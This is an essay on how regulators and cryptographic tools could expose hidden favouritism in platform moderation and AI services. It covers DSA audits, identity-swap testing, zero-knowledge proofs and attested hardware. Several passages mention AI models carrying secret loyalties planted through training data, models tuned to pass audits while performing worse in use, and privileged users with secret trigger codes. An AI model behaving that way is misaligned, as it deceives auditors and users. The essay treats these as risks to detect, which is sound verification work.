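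Reperformance would be the most useful of these for finding an exception, but the auditors often used weaker methods. EY accepted users' stated ages when it checked whether Meta could identify minors. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two platforms differ. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the platform correctly separated minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures.

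KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not establish whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who acknowledged such limits reached negative conclusions, while unsupported claims in other cases received positive ones. A platform could therefore get a better result from an auditor who looked less closely.

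The first audits also left out some of the most relevant areas. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) reports that Meta's auditor declined to assess most of its measures for identifying and reducing risks because the Commission was already investigating them. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give negative opinions on matters under investigation. X then changed its auditor while every other company kept theirs, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025). The change could make other companies' auditors more reluctant to criticize their clients, though it doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI for its criticism.

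Some audits cover Article 14, including X's *Independent Audit* (2024). KPMG (2026) found that the article was still a recurring problem across the industry in the second round of audits. Article 14 also requires terms to be clear and accessible, so a platform can fail for reasons unrelated to favouritism.

Auditors could also use their access to check the public records. Zornetta (2026) examines their role in verifying what platforms disclose. An auditor could count the restrictions in a platform's own log and compare the total with the number the platform sent to the Commission. This would catch missing entries, but neither total would include decisions to leave a post up unless the log recorded them.

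Audits and risk reports may also miss an exception because they concentrate on process. A regulator could learn from them that Meta reviews its lists every year, but not whether listed users' posts that break the rules stay up longer. The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025) notes that the DSA doesn't define those three words, its standard for measures to reduce risks, so companies and auditors have some latitude in interpreting them.

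### Access for researchers and inspectors

Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to use Article 40 to request internal data from the largest platforms. Their research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections. They apply through a national regulator, which for Meta is Ireland's media commission. The platform can object that sharing the data would weaken security or expose trade secrets.

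Meta would probably raise both objections to releasing the names on its lists. Researchers could instead ask for a table of flagged posts showing how long each one waited, what Meta decided and whether the account was on a list. This would reveal unequal treatment without identifying anyone.

The Commission can investigate a platform without its agreement. Article 69 lets its inspectors enter a company's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its algorithms and business practices. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to help. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could use these powers to get the full list that the Oversight Board never got.

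The Commission can also order a company to preserve evidence. In January 2025 it told X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year, and requested documents about recent changes. Such records could show whether engineers had given Elon Musk's account a multiplier. But the order came six months after the jump in his view counts, so X might already have discarded some records from that week.

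Regulators should ask for every list, label, threshold, setting or instruction that can change an outcome because of who the user is. A request only for "whitelists" might get a truthful but useless answer, because companies have called their exceptions "technical corrections", "creator labels", "heating" and "mistake prevention", and Facebook denied "whitelisting" under its own narrow definition. Bernard noted that Meta's risk report on Facebook mentioned many internal tools and lists, which could help regulators decide what to request.

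Regulators can also use evidence from other countries. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's European risk reports with evidence from American lawsuits about harm to minors, and found that each legal system produced different evidence. Since New Mexico's case against Meta revealed the number of American accounts in cross-check, the Commission could ask Meta for the European number as of the same date.

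### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's recent cases concern other parts of the DSA. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), it accused both companies of denying researchers adequate access to public data. It also accused Meta of making it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions.

In November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to fix its reporting and appeal systems legally binding, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Better appeals would help ordinary users correct mistakes, which is part of what cross-check does for listed users, but they wouldn't reveal who is on a list.

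In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* describes how the American government denounced the fine and has attacked the DSA as a tool of censorship. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports another preliminary finding against Meta in July 2026.

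In its scam advertising case against Meta, the European Commission relied on public sources, Meta's replies to its requests for information, and complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings in December 2026, more than two and a half years later. The risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports, which suggests that making a company describe a problem every year does little to fix it.

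None of these findings is about better treatment for listed accounts. The Commission has the power to investigate cross-check, but it has not yet used these cases to establish whether such a program breaks Article 14.

### Britain's duty to apply terms consistently

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 addresses unequal enforcement more explicitly. Section 10 requires platforms to explain in their terms how they protect users from illegal content, and to apply those terms consistently. This duty took effect in March 2025, and a similar one for terms that protect children followed in July.

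The Act also places broader duties on the largest platforms, known as Category 1 services. They may remove posts or ban users only in line with their terms, must have systems for removing what their terms say they will remove, and must apply those terms consistently. These duties cover both banning an ordinary user by mistake and leaving up a senator's post that breaks the terms.

Before these duties can apply, the regulator, Ofcom, has to publish a register of Category 1 services. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the criteria for Category 1 in court. At the end of 2025, Ofcom was planning to publish the register in July 2026. Until the broader duties apply to a platform, its duty to be consistent covers only its terms about illegal content and children's safety. That duty might not cover a post that breaks the platform's own rule against publishing home addresses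 but doesn't break the law.

A platform could satisfy a consistency duty by writing its exception into its terms. If the terms said that government accounts got an extra review, the platform would comply by giving every government account that review. The duty is therefore most useful against hidden exceptions, because a platform must either disclose the exception or give it up.

Ofcom can require a company to supply information and to demonstrate how its algorithms work, and its staff can watch tests remotely. It could use this power to have a platform process the same post under two identities.

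### A privilege that the law requires

The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations a privilege similar to cross-check. Under Article 18, which has applied since August 2025, an outlet can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and subject to recognised editorial standards. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must normally explain its reasons and give the outlet 24 hours to reply before removing or restricting the outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms. This requirement doesn't apply when the platform acts to meet certain DSA duties, such as protecting minors or reducing systemic risks.

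The privilege European law gives media outlets is much more open than Meta's cross-check. Anyone can read the criteria, and platforms must publish most of what an outlet declares. Meta had refused to let users apply for cross-check, but European law now requires it to let media outlets apply for this privilege. A state propaganda outlet could still falsely declare itself independent, so the platform has to examine the claims.

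Platforms must also publish yearly figures on how often they restricted these outlets and how often they rejected declarations. Meta includes such a report on its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page. These figures can inform debate about whether the privilege does more good than harm. A fixed 24 hours is also far shorter than the average time listed users' posts waited in cross-check in 2021 and 2022.

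Britain's law includes a comparable protection. Category 1 platforms will have to notify recognised news publishers and consider their objections before removing their content.

### How a regulator could audit for exceptions

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors imitate users and record how algorithms respond. This would improve on many of the first audits, but newly created accounts would never be on a hidden list of privileged users. A regulator with access to internal systems can run tests using the identities of real accounts, without involving their owners.

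The regulator would first order the platform to preserve its records, then obtain the full decision log and every exception list. The log should include posts that software flagged but the platform left up. It should also give the time of each step, the score, the user's earlier strikes, the version of the policy and any override. The bypass codes for donor organs show how useful a record of overrides can be, even if staff don't always enter the true reason.

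The next step is to test whether the log is complete. Researchers could collect public posts that appear to break a rule, report them and keep copies. The regulator would then look for each report in the log. If it found all of 300 randomly chosen reports, it could be 95% confident that the log was missing no more than about 1% of similar ones. But if the platform had left out only reports about listed accounts, and those made up 0.3% of the reports, a sample of 300 would include about one of them on average. The regulator should therefore draw a separate sample of reports about posts by officials, celebrities and large advertisers.

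It would also compare the log with the total number of posts and flags, in case an exception had switched off logging, as the flag on Anthropic's contractor accounts did.

The regulator can then re-run the recorded decisions under the stated policy. Software can do this for fixed rules, such as removal above a certain score. If the platform no longer has the model that produced a score, the regulator can start from the recorded score and re-run the later steps. This would miss favouritism in the scoring itself, so platforms should have to keep old versions of their models.

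The regulator should first run the test system on logged decisions, unchanged. If the results don't match the recorded outcomes, the platform may have supplied a different system from the one that made those decisions. Finally, the regulator swaps the account's identity and keeps everything else the same, including the account's strikes.

Suppose a platform's policy is to record a strike for any post that scores 0.90 or more and remove the post within a day. A reviewer decides what to do with posts that score between 0.70 and 0.90. The table shows seven invented decisions. In the swap, an unlisted account with the same record replaces the original account.

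| Account and score | Recorded outcome | Re-run under the stated policy | Re-run with identity swapped | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, 0.95 | Removed in an hour, strike | Removed within a day, strike | Removed in an hour, strike | Policy followed |
| Senator, 0.95 | Left up | Removed within a day, strike | Removed in an hour, strike | Full exemption |
| Singer, 0.92 | Removed after six days, strike | Removed within a day, strike | Removed in an hour, strike | Delayed enforcement |
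| Footballer, 0.93 | Removed in an hour, no strike | Removed within a day, strike | Removed in an hour, strike | Lighter penalty |
| Shopkeeper, 0.96 | Left up | Removed within a day, strike | Left up | Fault unrelated to identity |
| Retailer, 0.80 | Reviewer left it up | Either outcome allowed | Eight of ten reviewers remove it | Possible leniency |
| Minister, score unknown | No entry in the log | Cannot re-run | Cannot re-run | Incomplete log |

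The shopkeeper's case shows why the regulator needs both tests. Re-running the policy reveals that the platform made a mistake, but the swap shows that the platform would have made the same mistake for someone else. Without the swap, the regulator could wrongly accuse the platform of favouring shopkeepers.

In the retailer's case, by contrast, the policy lets the reviewer decide, so leaving the post up doesn't contradict it. The regulator could show the post to ten reviewers who don't know who wrote it. If eight would remove it, there was still about a one-in-five chance that a reviewer would leave it up without favouritism. The chance of five such decisions in a row in the retailer's favour, without favouritism, would be only about 1 in 3,000.

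A working test system would also largely solve the sampling problem that outsiders face. The regulator could score one violating post, then run the later steps under every account identity on the platform. Accounts that got a different result from others with the same record would make up the exception list, even if the company had never compiled one. Facebook has 264 million monthly users in the EU, so testing 20 rules would take about 5.3 billion runs. That is feasible if each run only checks the account and doesn't repeat the scoring.

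This search would miss favours that depend on human reviewers' decisions. It would also miss an exception that applies only on certain days or to certain topics, unless the regulator tested those conditions.

### Insiders and embedded assessors

A regulator may need an insider to know where to look. Employees or former employees revealed cross-check, TikTok's heating and Uber's Greyball. In April 2024, the Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports of DSA breaches by the largest platforms. An employee could provide the internal name of a list or the team that runs it, and the Commission could then demand the records.

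The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bars employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing workers who report breaches of certain areas of EU law, including consumer protection and privacy. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but doesn't have to prove a breach. Protection is less certain for an employee who finds favourable treatment that is unfair but probably lawful. British law also protects some disclosures in the public interest, including reports to regulators.

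Regulators' powers over platforms under the DSA don't automatically extend to a company that only provides an AI model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and, if necessary, access their source code, but only to check compliance with that act or investigate systemic risks. Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies therefore still depends on voluntary agreements.

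In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each assess the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

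Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. If an assessor found that one customer had looser safety filters and the company redacted the customer's name, the public would learn that an exception existed but not who benefited.

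METR's assessment covered the pace of research, not whether the company treats its users alike. To look for user-specific exceptions, an assessor would need to see account flags, the rules that route requests to different models, customer-specific instructions and the settings that switch off filters. Employee-like access could let an assessor see these records at Anthropic. At OpenAI, that depends on whether the agreed scope includes them.

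## Cryptographic proof that one policy was applied to everyone

A regulator who re-runs a platform's decisions has to trust the platform to keep honest records and keep using the system it showed the regulator. Joshua Kroll and six co-authors proposed a stronger safeguard in *Accountable algorithms*. The operator seals its policy before making any decisions, then accompanies each decision with a mathematical proof that the sealed policy produced it. Anyone can check the proofs, even if the policy stays secret.

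Some policies have to be kept secret. If a tax authority published its criteria for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats could use them to avoid being audited. But if the authority doesn't seal its criteria before it sees any tax returns, an official could read a friend's return and then write criteria that spare that friend.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The operator can publish a cryptographic commitment to its policy, which is a short string computed from the policy file and a random key. Nobody can work out the file from the commitment, and the operator can't later produce a different file that matches it. If a court orders the operator to reveal the file and key, the court can check that the policy is the original one. An operator that refuses, or says it has lost the key, can't prove what the policy was, and the court may assume that the policy would have hurt the operator's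 case.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a contractor could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices. For an automated decision, the operator commits to the policy, the facts of the case and the outcome, then proves that applying the policy to those facts gives that outcome. If every proof refers to the same policy commitment, the operator used the same policy every time.

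### A secret exception in a toy system

Suppose a platform gives a post 2 points for each threat and 3 for each detail of a private address, and removes any post that scores 6 or more. It keeps the point values secret so that people can't write posts that score just under the limit.

The platform commits to each number by combining it with a random "blinding" number. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. For the 2 points it picks the blinding number 1, and for the 3 points it picks 2:

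2² × 3¹ = 12, remainder 12

2³ × 3² = 72, remainder 3

It publishes 12 and 3. These numbers don't reveal the points, because for any number of points from 0 to 10, some blinding number would give the same result.

The angry neighbour now posts one threat with a street name and a house number. The score is 2 + (2 × 3) = 8, so the platform removes the post. As proof, it reveals the score and the combined blinding number, 1 + (2 × 2) = 5. Anyone can count the threats and address details in the post, then combine the published commitments in the same proportions:

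12¹ × 3² = 108, remainder 16

The platform's answer should give the same remainder, and it does:

2⁸ × 3⁵ = 62,208, remainder 16

This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so combining the commitments adds up the hidden points exactly as the policy does.

A senator then posts the same words, and the platform wants to leave them up by claiming a score of 3. The check gives a different result:

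2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, remainder 12

To pass, the platform would need another blinding number that brings the remainder back to 16. With numbers this small, it could find one by trial and error (7 works). Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find one in a realistic time.

The platform could try to cheat in other ways. If it used different points for senators, the proof wouldn't match the published commitments. If it claimed that the post contained no threat, anyone could read the post and see otherwise. If it admitted that the score was 8 but left the post up, people would see a post that should have been removed.

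In this toy system, an outsider could work out the secret points from the scores of two different posts. More general proofs can hide the score too. The prover turns the whole program into equations, commits to the values at every step and proves that all the equations hold. Most of the systems below use a ZK-SNARK, a short proof that can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover.

Someone has to check the proofs, and the senator has no reason to. *Accountable algorithms* points out that people who audit the decisions made about them won't correct a departure from the rules if it favours them. The platform would therefore have to publish the proofs, or at least send them to anyone who reported the post.

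Policies that include random choices need another safeguard, because an operator could keep drawing random numbers until one suited a favoured person. An American court convicted a lottery association's employee who had installed software on the computer that ran the draw and used that software to buy winning tickets. *Accountable algorithms* recommends combining random numbers from several sources, including one that the operator can't control.

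### Proofs for ranking models and chatbots

When Twitter published its code in March 2023, it kept its ranking model's trained weights private. Less than three weeks later, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to check the model anyway, in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. Twitter would commit to the model and give users a proof of each post's score. The team prepared three example proofs, and a laptop could check each one in 8.4 milliseconds.

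The proofs cover only the ranking model, so Twitter could still multiply Elon Musk's score by 1,000 afterwards. Kang and his colleagues suggested that users request proofs for a suspicious post and for the others in their feed, then compare the scores. If a post with a score of 0.02 appeared above several with 0.05, a step after the model had moved it up. That step could be an ordinary rule, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed, so Twitter would have to provide proofs for the later steps too.

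*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) measures the computation such proofs require, and *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) extends them to larger models.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKML* | Twitter's ranking model | 48 million | 6 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 7 kB |
| *ZKML* | Small version of GPT-2 | 81 million | 61 minutes | 19 seconds | 28 kB |
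| *ZKTorch* | GPT-J | 6 billion | 23 minutes | 63 seconds | 6.5 MB |
| *ZKTorch* | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 44 minutes | 100 seconds | 23 MB |

The two systems ran on different computers, but when compared on the same one, *ZKTorch* cut the proving time for GPT-2 from an hour to ten minutes. That is fast progress, but still far from practical for a chatbot. The Llama 2 figure is for a single token, or word fragment, on a server with 4 terabytes of memory, so proving a 200-token reply would take about six days. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the best commercial models of 2026 are probably much larger.

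Smaller models are cheaper to audit. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZkAudit. The operator commits to its training data and model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then submit a question as a program, and the operator returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program honestly.

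The team tried this on a film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings. To check whether an operator was suppressing a film, they estimated where the model would rank it against a random sample of other films. The check cost $0.42 with a margin of error of 5 percentage points and $10.59 with a margin of 1 point. A more thorough audit, which trained the model twice to see how a change in its inputs or settings affected the recommendations, cost $8,456.

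The cheaper audits cost about $0.0007 per sampled film. At that price, Meta could prove 100 million moderation decisions a day for about $70,000. If each proof took as long as the one for Twitter's ranking model, Meta would need about 415,000 servers running continuously.

Proving only a sample would take much less computing time. The platform would first commit to every decision, and an auditor would then choose some at random for it to prove. Proving 3,000 scores from Twitter's ranking model would take one server about 12 days and would probably catch an exception that affects one decision in 1,000.

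A platform could also leave the classifier out of most proofs. Exceptions such as allowlists and lighter penalties take effect after the classifier has scored a post, in steps that do little more than compare numbers and look up records. Proving those steps should take far less computation than proving a neural network's output. A platform could prove these steps for every decision and prove the classifier's scores for only a sample.

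### Certifying a model, and proving how it was trained

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such proofs could prevent one kind of fairwashing, in which an operator switches models after an audit. In the paper's example, an insurer commits to the model it uses to decide claims. An auditor tests the model, receives proofs that the results come from the committed version, and certifies the commitment. Each customer then gets a proof that the same model decided their claim.

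The certificate is only as reliable as the test. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine earlier designs allowed a model to do well in the audit and much worse in use, at least if the provider knew the test data beforehand. They recommend fresh test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

Proofs of training could eventually help auditors detect secret loyalties by letting them check whether a model's training data contained examples that favoured a particular person. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this work is beginning to produce prototypes. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree met fairness constraints during training. Kaizen is designed to make proofs practical for neural networks, which learn over many small steps.

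*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) applies the idea to large language models. The auditor learns that the committed weights produce the stated result on a public set of texts, but nothing more about the weights. The proofs are short enough for customers to check without the computing power the company needed to make them.

A valid proof of training doesn't show that the data was harmless. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against someone planting bad examples in the data, and an insider might create a secret loyalty that way.

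People who rely on these proofs have to trust the proof system, though not the operator. The fastest version of *ZKML* uses public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all of those numbers could forge proofs. More than 75 parties contributed to the parameters, which are secure if at least one party was honest. A slower version doesn't need parameters generated this way. Users of either version also have to trust that the software translated the model into equations correctly, which *ZKML* doesn't formally prove.

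### Hardware that reports what it runs

Remote attestation uses a chip to verify which program a server is running. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. A user's device sends its request only after checking the signature and finding the fingerprint on a public list. This takes much less computation than proving every calculation, so companies can already use it with large AI models.

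Apple does this in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to "running publicly listed software". Apple also promised to publish the software so researchers could inspect it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any special access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage.

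An AI company could use the same approach to show that its safety filters run for everyone. A flag like the one that switched off Anthropic's filters for contractors would then be visible in the published code. But the code might read a list of exempt accounts from a separate file, so the chip would have to include that file in the fingerprint.

Users have to trust the chip's maker to protect the signing keys and to design hardware that attackers can't tamper with. Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. It has since expanded to Google Cloud, where it relies on hardware from Nvidia, Intel and Google (Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the design). Apple kept its privacy requirements the same, but a flaw in another company's chip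 could now undermine them.

### Servers that don't know who is asking

Private Cloud Compute also aims for non-targetability, which VentureBeat explains means that an attacker should be unable to go after one user's data without a broad, detectable attack on the whole system. For instance, someone who broke into a few servers shouldn't be able to steer a chosen person's requests to them. The security firm Trail of Bits called this a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning before, and said it reduces the danger from hardware that leaks data (Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024)).

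Apple's aim is privacy, but hiding users' identities would also prevent some favouritism. A server that can't identify who sent a request can't look the sender up on an allowlist.

A service could still restrict access to paying customers with blind signatures. The customer's device creates a random token and puts it in the digital equivalent of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The company checks the account and signs the outside, which also signs the token inside. The device later takes out the signed token and sends it with a request. The company recognises its signature but can't tell which customer the token came from. An independent relay can hide the device's network address.

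Users have to trust the relay and the company not to combine their records. They also need a way to check that the company signs everyone's token with the same key, because it could otherwise use a second key to mark favoured customers. A request may also identify its sender, for example if a senator mentions their office or a privileged user includes a secret code that the model has learned to recognise.

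### Exceptions that a valid proof can miss

A committed policy may itself contain the exception. If the toy platform's policy were "remove posts that score 6 or more, unless the author is account 4417", the platform could truthfully prove that every decision followed it. *Accountable algorithms* concedes that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good, but its definition of the term rules out policies that single people out by name or by a combination of traits such as postal code, gender and birth month.

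The article proposes proving properties of the policy as well as of each decision. A lender could prove that an applicant would have got the same credit score if their gender had been different, or that the policy uses only certain inputs. A platform could likewise prove that swapping the account number never changes the outcome. It would also have to disclose which inputs the policy uses, because a rule for accounts with over 100 million followers could cover a handful of people without naming them.

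This reply works less well for language models because they accept whatever a user writes. A company could prove that every customer got the same weights even if those weights contained a secret loyalty to one customer.

A proof can also miss exceptions made after the step it covers. A proof about Meta's classifier would not cover the technical corrections in cross-check, which cancel enforcement after a post has been flagged. Kroll and his co-authors would have the operator commit to the final outcome of the whole process, so that an override either appears in the policy or makes the proof fail. Someone must still check that the committed outcome is what really happened, which is easy for a removed post but hard for a strike or a reduction in reach. *ZKML* likewise says that its proofs need to be combined with other techniques, such as trusted databases.

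An operator could also keep a case out of the system, as Anthropic did by accident when its contractors' exchanges bypassed its filters. Users' software could reject any reply that came without a proof, but a privileged user would accept replies without one. In content moderation, a platform could give a signed receipt to everyone who reports a post. If the platform then issued no decision and proof, the receipt would be evidence that it had skipped the case.

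Operators can change the policy too. *Accountable algorithms* reports that American officials have replaced certified voting software with updated, uncertified versions. Commitments would expose a secret switch, because the new software's proofs wouldn't match the old commitment. But platforms have good reasons to update their spam rules often, and a platform could openly commit to a lenient policy for the hour in which a senator posted. An auditor should therefore check every version, how long it was in force and whose posts it covered.

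The system can prove that a senator's post went to the right number of human reviewers and record what they decided, but no proof can establish that they judged it as strictly as anyone else's. *Accountable algorithms* accepts that many rules leave room for judgement and recommends designing software so that courts and other overseers can review decisions afterwards.

### When the rules depend on a user's record

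Hiding users' identities from a platform makes it hard to penalise repeat offenders, because a platform that closes accounts after several strikes has to know whose strikes to count. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because the platform still sees the account, which is hidden only from the people checking the proofs. The platform can include the strike count among the committed facts. After each decision, it would commit to the new count and prove that it had added any new strike and removed only expired ones.

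It would also have to publish the latest commitment for every account, perhaps under a pseudonym. Otherwise, it could spare a footballer by using his total from before his last violation.

An identity-blind service could instead issue tokens that show only that the holder has fewer than three strikes. The tokens would have to expire quickly, or someone who got a third strike could keep using an old one. If a user broke the rules in an anonymous request, the service would also need a way to link that request to an account. The more easily it can do this, the more easily it can single out the people it wants to favour.

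A token could similarly show that someone is a verified security tester without revealing their name. All testers would then get the same treatment when they used the model, but the company would still know who they were when they applied. If the company waived the checks for a large customer, that customer's token would look like everyone else's.
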